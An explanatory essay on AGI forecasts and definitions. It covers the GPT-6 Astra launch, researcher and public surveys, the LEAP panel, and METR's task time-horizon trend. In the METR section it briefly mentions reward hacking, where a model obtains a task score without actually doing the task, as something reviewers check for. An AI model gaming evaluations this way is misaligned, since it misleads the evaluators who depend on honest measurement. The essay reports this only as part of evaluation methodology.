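# Short and long AGI timelines among AI researchers, and whether current models are really intelligent

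## Two questions: when AGI will arrive, and whether today's models are intelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when such a system will arrive and about whether today's AI models are intelligent. People often treat the two disputes as one.

Both questions came up in September 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualifies. The company was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). When reporters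 asked about a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this phrase as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term.

Other researchers objected within days. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and offered to eat his hat if they didn't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejected the claim, arguing that no definition of AGI is stable enough to test it against. Both spoke to Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A better model might satisfy Walsh but would not address Johnson's objection.

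Astra is a large language model, a kind of neural network, which is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a passage of text, correcting the settings when it predicts badly. Predicting well requires a grasp of grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Further training, much of it by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), turns the model into a system that answers questions, reasons through problems and acts.

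The best models of late 2026 operate software directly. In demonstrations, OpenAI's Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, and the company also lists circuit-board layout and drafting tax returns among the model's abilities. Astra also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI chose these examples, and Fried cautioned at the launch that it remained to be seen how reliably Astra would do such work outside the demonstrations. Models now speed up AI research as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

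### A timeline is a distribution

In this debate, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. It can be drawn as a rising curve, F(t), the probability that AGI exists by year t. The median is the year at which F(t) reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the years at which it reaches 25% and 75%. Two people can share a median of 2045 while one has quartiles of 2030 and 2060 and the other has 2043 and 2047. Only the first has much reason to take seriously the chance of AGI within a few years.

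The curve also need not reach 100%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public. In the spring 2026 wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. The median year, if agreement occurred, was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

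The 2050 median therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two parts gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with another 20% spread over the rest of the century and 20% left for later or never. On these figures, the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

Another source of confusion is the mode, the single most likely year. AGI cannot arrive in the past but may be many decades away, so these distributions tend to have a long right-hand tail, which makes the median later than the mode. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes off in 2027, and many readers took the title as the forecast. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.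 One of them had already explained, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff had moved to 2028, that others on the team had later medians, and that readers might treat the story as about an 80th-percentile fast case. Still, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, several newspapers afterwards compared the team's old modes with its new medians and so overstated how much later its forecasts had become.

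Surveys of many researchers need one more step, from individual curves to a group curve. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. On each question about dates, a respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a gamma distribution to the three points; that is a smooth, right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, so it usually passes near the points and not exactly through them. Then they averaged everyone's curves:

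F̄(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

The survey's headline year is the one at which this average reaches 50%, which can be a year that hardly anyone in the group would have picked. 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that individual answers in the 2023 survey ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away. Averaging them mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people.

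The way the three points are collected also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and named a year for each, while the other half received fixed years and named a probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, defined below, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years with the first method and 34 years with the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, and gave both equal weight.

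### Four definitions, four finish lines

A date means little until one knows what is supposed to happen on it. Four definitions carry much of the weight in this debate.

The main term in the 2023 survey is *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

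*Full automation of labour* comes from the same survey but was put to a different group of respondents. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, with the same exception for jurors and the same emphasis on feasibility. Full automation of labour arrives when such machines "could be built" for every occupation, even if they don't exist yet.

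*AGI on the LEAP definition* is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

*Levels of AGI* is a grading scheme from Google DeepMind, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*. They grade a system on performance (how well it does a task) and on generality (over how wide a range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills):

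| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None; ordinary software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people |

"Skilled" means that the comparison group has the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. The team deliberately did not specify how many tasks count as "most".

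Suppose a system outperforms 90% of professionals at all desk work, but costs three times their wages to run and cannot wire a house. It would count as AGI under LEAP's definition and as Expert AGI under DeepMind's. It would not count as high-level machine intelligence, because it fails at a task and costs more than the workers it outperforms. For the same reasons, it would not have brought full automation of labour. A weaker system that matched the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks would reach only DeepMind's Competent level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adopts that level as its threshold for AGI, and Morris and colleagues think it best matches many earlier definitions. They place OpenAI's charter definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels higher, at Exceptional.

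The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. The two dates should be almost the same, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap of nearly 70 years surprising and do not claim to know its cause. They suggest that respondents may associate "occupation" with physical work more than "task", or may forecast adoption despite the instruction. The order of questions may also matter, because the occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Whatever the cause, the gap is a good reason not to treat either date as accurate to the nearest decade.

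Similar labels can also refer to different thresholds. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the initials HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence" with one group of respondents, and defined it as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Another group got the stricter "every task" wording.

Forecasters with short timelines are often predicting a different event. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, that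 a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Comparing that 2027 forecast with LEAP's 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because an automated AI researcher could exist for some time before any system beat top professionals in law, accounting and every other desk job. Forecasters also disagree about how long that would take.

### Performance and competence

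The second question, whether today's models are intelligent, is also ambiguous. It can be about *performance*, which is what a system does on a given test, or *competence*, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. With people, we infer competence from performance without much thought, because someone who can do hard sums can usually do many other things.

People often infer wider ability from skill at one task, but not with a pocket calculator. Its arithmetic is superhuman, yet nobody concludes that it could plan a budget or notice that a bill is wrong, because arithmetic alone doesn't show wider ability. DeepMind's scheme puts calculator software at Level 0.

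If a student has memorised the answers to an exam, the score does not even show competence in the subject, and changing the numbers in the questions would expose this. The AI equivalent is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) therefore want evaluators to use private questions that no model has seen. They also want a range of formats, since quirks in how a test presents a task can make a score understate or overstate a model's competence.

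It is also unclear whether a test measures the model or the software around it. A deployed model works inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for such a gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use and because the parts are getting harder to separate. This seems right for predicting how AI will affect office work, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the network itself understands anything.

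### Why one answer does not settle the other

DeepMind's scheme grades systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. Morris and colleagues state that an AGI need not think or understand as people do. Under such a definition, someone may believe that today's models understand nothing and still expect AGI in three years, either because researchers will soon supply what is missing or because the work never required understanding. Someone else may consider the models plainly intelligent but expect AGI late in the century, because their definition of AGI requires a system to do plumbing, run at low cost, or perform every occupation.

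| | AGI is near or already here | AGI is not near |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's models are intelligent** | Brockman, who believes OpenAI has reached AGI | Possible view: the models reason well, but the finish line takes in physical work and every occupation |
| **Today's models are not intelligent** | Possible view: the models lack something essential, which researchers will soon supply | The author of *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* |

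The forum post in the last cell gives the pessimistic answer to both questions. It argues that models cannot learn to see even as well as they handle text, that more data and computing power will not fix this, and that people who forecast AGI for dates such as 2029 dismiss the unsolved problems.

Many remarks that seem to answer both questions address only one. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet to learn. He was criticizing present models and gave no date for AGI. The LEAP experts forecast dates without judging whether the models are intelligent. Their median forecast is that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and that AGI, if it comes this century, will arrive only around 2050. A person could accept both forecasts whether or not they considered the 2030 system intelligent.

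For one group, the two questions cannot be separated. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defines AGI by generality alone and argues that it arrived with the first large language models. For anyone who uses that definition, calling today's models generally intelligent means saying that AGI is already here, so there is no arrival date left to forecast.

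## What researchers, forecasters and the public expect

Surveys since 2023 have given dates ranging from 2033 to 2116 for a 50% chance of something like human-level AI. Those two dates came from different people answering different questions, so interpreting the range requires separating real disagreement from the effects of wording.

### AI researchers in 2023

In October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, Grace and colleagues carried out what was, to their knowledge, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Its forecasts are now dated, because the respondents had seen none of the AI agents of the past two years. The survey is still useful because few others reach so many working researchers, and because it tested how much the wording of the questions affected the answers.

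For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts found people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022, reached 18,459 of them by email and offered $50 for taking part. About 15%, or 2,778 people, answered at least one question.

A 15% response rate is normal for a mailing of this size, but it leaves room for bias if people with strong views about AGI were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues avoided hinting at the survey's content in the invitation and later found no sign of a large bias. However, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts were overrepresented, but it also means that the survey's widely quoted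 dates come mostly from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%, alongside the results of two earlier rounds:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

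The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year. The date for full automation of labour slipped by 28 years in the first period and came forward by 48 in the second. The recent changes reflect a real shift in opinion in the field, not just a change of respondents. The 2022 round covered 738 people from two conferences, and the 2023 round added four more venues, but 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two, and their opinions closely matched those of the full sample.

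The size of the shift is harder to determine. Both rounds also included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine-learning paper. Forecasts for these moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven of the 32 moved later. It is unclear why similar respondents would revise these forecasts so little while revising their forecast for automating all human work by half a century.

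Part of the answer is arithmetic. When opinion shifts a little, the date at which a forecast reaches 50% moves by roughly the change in probability divided by the slope of the curve at that point:

Δt ≈ ΔF / F′(t)

The combined curve for high-level machine intelligence rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. The curve for full automation of labour rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. If researchers gave probabilities five points higher for every year, the date for high-level machine intelligence would move two or three years earlier and the date for full automation about ten. Because the full-automation curve is so flat, a 48-year jump needs a change of perhaps 20 points, which is large but which a person could plausibly make after a startling year.

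### What the 69-year gap says about the answers

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to a question about tasks, which 1,714 people answered, or one about occupations, which 774 answered. The two groups should therefore have held similar beliefs beforehand, so the 69-year gap between their forecasts must come from the questions and their context. Chance is a poor explanation because the gap has exceeded 60 years in all three rounds of the survey.

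The most obvious possible cause of the 69-year gap is the series of questions about surgeons and other jobs that came before the one on full automation. Also, only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That instruction seems unlikely to explain such a large gap unless a great many researchers expect a disruption such as a war or a collapse.

Most respondents probably had no date in mind when they opened the survey, and worked one out from whatever the question made them think about. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery will think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

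The same survey also contained a third, indirect forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated that pace and got a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years (2047) from the direct question about tasks and 93 years (2116) from the one about occupations. This is some reason to take 2047 more seriously than 2116, but not a strong one, because human-level performance in one area of AI is an easier target than doing everything better and more cheaply than people. On the other hand, the extrapolation assumed a steady pace, while 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% in the first.

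The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI is already contributing new mathematical results, including Astra's work on the gaps between primes, much sooner than they expected. Respondents judged poorly which kinds of intellectual work would be hard for machines, which should lower confidence in their forecasts of when AI will be able to do all such work.

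The surveys can still be useful. If the way a question is asked shapes the answers, a single date deserves much less weight than how answers to the same question change over time or differ between groups.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly and gives experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, so answers can be compared over time and between groups. Its experts are a broader group than the 2023 respondents and include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists.

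In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the superforecasters largely agreed with the experts about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and that the superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

Since both years are conditional on agreement this century, finding the year by which AGI is more likely than not takes one more step. Let G(t) be the probability that the panel agrees by year t, given that it agrees at some point this century. The overall probability is then 0.8 × G(t), which reaches 50% when

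G(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

The median expert put G at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Linear interpolation puts it at 62.5% in about 2057. The superforecasters' date would also be later, around 2054, if their curve has the same shape.

Panellists forecast when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. To be confident that a system meets the definition, they would need to know how it compares with top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and at what price. Nobody is likely to have measured all of that. The dispute over Astra suggests how long such an argument could last. A majority could also agree too early, swayed by an impressive system that later turned out to have gaps. Still, a panel vote is a definite event to forecast, unlike the arrival of AGI.

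The forecasts are also seven months old, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. Panellists predicted how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

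Long-range expectations have moved much less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of these repeat participants ended within one level of their first rating. The panel has shown nothing like the sudden shift that Grace and colleagues saw between 2022 and 2023, at least on this question.

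### Computer scientists, safety leaders and company staff

A widely quoted 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, covered a narrower group. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging a method and gave no date, although people often cite the result as evidence of long timelines. Someone who expects a new idea to produce AGI by 2030 would give the same answer as someone who expects AGI in 2100.

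It is also unclear how the result applies to the models of late 2026, which were built with both more data and computing power and newer training methods. The AAAI respondents might disagree about whether these models are scaled-up versions of what they had in mind. The survey is good evidence that many researchers thought something was missing in 2025, but it doesn't show how long they thought it would take to find.

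Respondents to a February 2026 survey gave their AGI timelines ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. As in the 2023 survey, automation only had to be feasible, not adopted. Of the 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers, half gave a year between 2031 and 2036 for a 50% chance of AGI. The median was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier.

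All 59 gave dates of 2045 or earlier, so each of them expected AGI before the median expert on the forecasting panel did. The summit's definition leaves out the last 10% of roles, which should lead to earlier dates than "every occupation" would. But it also includes physical jobs, which the panel's definition excludes, and several respondents said that this had pushed their answers later. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The panel's definition is more demanding in some ways and easier in others, so wording alone probably does not explain the 17-year difference, and the two groups most likely disagree about when AGI will arrive.

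Company staff are also more bullish than the public, although the best evidence on them comes from a single company and gives no date for AGI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared US adults with employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Park (2026) describes the method in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026 and weighted the results to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its staff between 9 and 12 August and received 1,334 responses, from every department. The 91% figure below therefore covers salespeople and lawyers as well as AI researchers.

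| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030, on average | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The two middle rows cover only employed US adults, and the last row only those who use AI at work. The question about discoveries came from a list of eight tasks that began with writing routine emails. Respondents judged when AI would be technically able to do each task as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it for that.

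The 39% comes from only half of the US adults, because the other half were asked about 2027 instead of 2030. Sacher and colleagues also excluded members of the public who answered "don't know", between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Counting them would lower the share who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. In a repeat poll of 7,613 US adults in September, the figure was 44%, again excluding "don't know" answers. Adjustments of this size would not come close to closing the 52-point gap.

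Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to convert each person's answers into a growth rate for the US economy in 2030. The median was 17.1% for Anthropic staff and 5.4% for US adults. Even the lower figure is roughly double the usual US rate. The results therefore don't show a sceptical public, though few of those adults would think of themselves as forecasting an economic boom.

### Do researchers expect AGI sooner than the public?

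Where different groups have answered the same question, people closer to AI do expect faster progress. The clearest case is from the spring 2026 panel, whose members were asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public is also lowest in the ratings on Silver's scale, and Anthropic's staff are far ahead of US adults.

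An eight-hour software task is far short of AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's highlights give a median AGI date for experts and superforecasters but not for the public. Neither comparison isolates AI researchers, because the panel's experts and Anthropic's staff both include people who are not AI researchers. The superforecasters' answers also don't fit the idea that people who know more about AI expect it sooner. Most people would place their knowledge of AI between that of the experts and the public, yet they gave earlier dates than the experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI.

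Results from different surveys are not a reliable substitute for the missing comparison. On the panel's figures, the median expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while 39% of US adults expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030. This does not show that the public expects AGI sooner than the experts do, because a system could make one great discovery and still be very bad at most office jobs. The 39% is also the share of people who answered yes, not a probability, and someone who thought the chance was 55% would count the same as someone who was certain.

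It is unclear whether university researchers expect full automation of labour sooner or later than the public does, because Grace and colleagues surveyed only researchers. The researchers' combined forecast of 2116 looks cautious, and a member of the public could easily name an earlier date. But a lay sample given the same series of questions about surgeons and truck drivers might have named an even later one.

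### Why the groups differ

The effect of question wording has the best evidence, because Grace and colleagues tested it by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. Asking for years instead of probabilities halved the forecast time to high-level machine intelligence, and asking about tasks instead of occupations brought the date forward by decades. They also cite another project in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking.

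Wording is therefore the first explanation to check when two surveys disagree. But wording cannot explain much of the difference within the spring 2026 panel, where everyone got the same questions, or between Anthropic's staff and the public, who got mostly the same ones.

Self-selection clearly matters for the safety leaders. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to devote their careers to its dangers, and organisers of a summit on those dangers have little reason to invite them. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. The summit group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, while the median was 5% when AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in 2023 about the next 100 years. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.25).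 Selecting worried people therefore also selects, to some extent, people with short timelines. The attendees' forecasts may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are.

Something similar probably happens at AI companies, since people who expect little from AI are unlikely to take a job at Anthropic. No survey has measured how much of the 52-point gap comes from who the company attracts and how much from what they learn there.

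Sacher and colleagues favour the second possibility. They point out that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong. Staff and the public seem to hold similar theories of the economy, and on this view they differ in their experience of what AI can do.

That experience differs even among people who use AI every week, some of whom ask a chatbot for a recipe while others spend the day supervising agents. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half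 their working week to read everything their agents produce.

The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today, which is a problem for this explanation. If heavy use of the best models mainly taught people about abilities that the public had missed, the groups should already disagree about current AI. Perhaps daily use instead shows people how fast AI is changing. An employee who has watched a succession of models take over parts of their job may expect this to continue, while an occasional user sees only the latest version. This is plausible but speculative. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Tracking expectations in the same way, starting on each new employee's first day, would do much to separate the effects of experience from self-selection.

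Inside knowledge is another possible explanation. Staff at AI companies may know about unreleased models and research that outsiders will hear about months later. This could well shorten their timelines, but the surveys don't test this directly. The superforecasters do show, though, that people can expect faster progress than a panel of experts without working at an AI company.

Within mainstream AI research, field of study seems to make little difference. Respondents from the four venues that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 had views similar to those from the original two. The region where researchers had studied made a clearer difference. In all three rounds, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. The reason is unclear. The AAAI result might reflect the society's wide membership,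 which includes people who work on approaches other than neural networks and have professional reasons to think those approaches necessary, though this is also speculation.

Sceptics tend to cite financial interest first. Anthropic's employees do have a stake in the belief that AI will soon be enormously capable, and people can come to believe sincerely what it pays them to believe. But the results don't fit well with the idea that staff are simply talking up their product, because they should then exaggerate what it can do now, and on that point Anthropic's staff and the public are close. A subtler bias that affected only beliefs about the future would fit the figures as well as the explanation from experience does. A reasonable way to look for it would be to compare employees who hold a lot of company stock with colleagues in the same jobs who hold little.

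## The case that AGI is near

Most people who expect AGI within a few years rely on some version of four premises:

1. Measured abilities have grown steadily for years.
2. The inputs behind that growth, chiefly money and computing power, will keep growing.
3. AI now speeds up AI research.
4. No ability that models lacked has stayed missing for long.

If all four are true, AI should soon match experts at most cognitive work. A steady trend might be enough for fairly short timelines, but forecasts of 2027 or 2028 depend heavily on AI research speeding up.

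The usual evidence for steady growth is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it is hard to tell what a benchmark score means for real work, and human working time is easier to interpret.

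METR starts by timing people on tasks, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

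It then puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. A program scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

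Here a reflects how capable the model is, and b reflects how sharply its success rate falls each time the tasks double in length. The 50% horizon is the length at which a − b·log₂ t equals zero. For 80% success it must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which gives

t₈₀ = t₅₀ / 2^(1.39/b)

If b is 0.5, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so the same model can have a horizon of hours on one chart and days on another.

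A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; models are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

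| Model | METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November with a longer and more varied set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Astra figure, citing The Information. This figure is presumably for 50% success, like the others. Faisal also reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold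 at the seven-month doubling time that Wijk and colleagues found for the period since 2019.

The table gives a similar rate. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, and Astra was released 17 months after o3, so each doubling took a little under four months. This is only a rough check because METR changed its tasks during that period.

### Extrapolating the trend

In May 2026 the best 80% horizon was the 3.1 hours of Anthropic's Mythos. Reaching eight hours, a full working day, takes

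log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

This takes about 5.5 months at four months per doubling, until late October 2026, or about 10 months at seven months per doubling, until around the end of February 2027. The expert panel's median for the same milestone was 2030, about three years later than even the slower trend implies.

It is not clear that any model has passed an 80% horizon of eight hours yet. Astra's working week is probably a 50% horizon, so it is not directly comparable. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours when no model had an 80% horizon above 1.5 hours, so its 50% horizon was at least eight times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is five hours or less. The seven-month trend predicts 5.8 hours for late November, and the four-month trend predicts 9.4. On this rough conversion, the slower trend has done better since May, perhaps because Mythos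 was an unusually large jump. Still, the eight-hour milestone now seems about one or two doublings away, so 2030 looks much too late.

Earlier extrapolations mostly underestimated progress. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at an MIT research centre, used the seven-month trend to predict that a model would do a full day's intellectual work with 50% success in early 2027. Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark a year before that date, at least on software. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), and Astra has since reached about 40 hours.

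### Objections to the measure

The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while AGI is supposed to cover most cognitive work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this objection by applying a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. These results support the trend but make it much harder to say which horizon would amount to AGI.

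Another objection is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. Each task is self-contained and a program can check its result, whereas most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and knowledge of what happened last month. METR largely accepts this. It says its human timings resemble those of a new hire or freelancer, not an experienced employee, and it has found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

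Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure how much the tidiness matters. Naam takes data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work and compares models' 80% horizons on that work with the horizons METR's trend implies for the same models. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap of this size would matter less than it seems to. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about 20 months. That would delay AGI but hardly rule it out this decade. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence,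 but the growth rate of horizons on real work matters more to the forecast than the current size of the gap.

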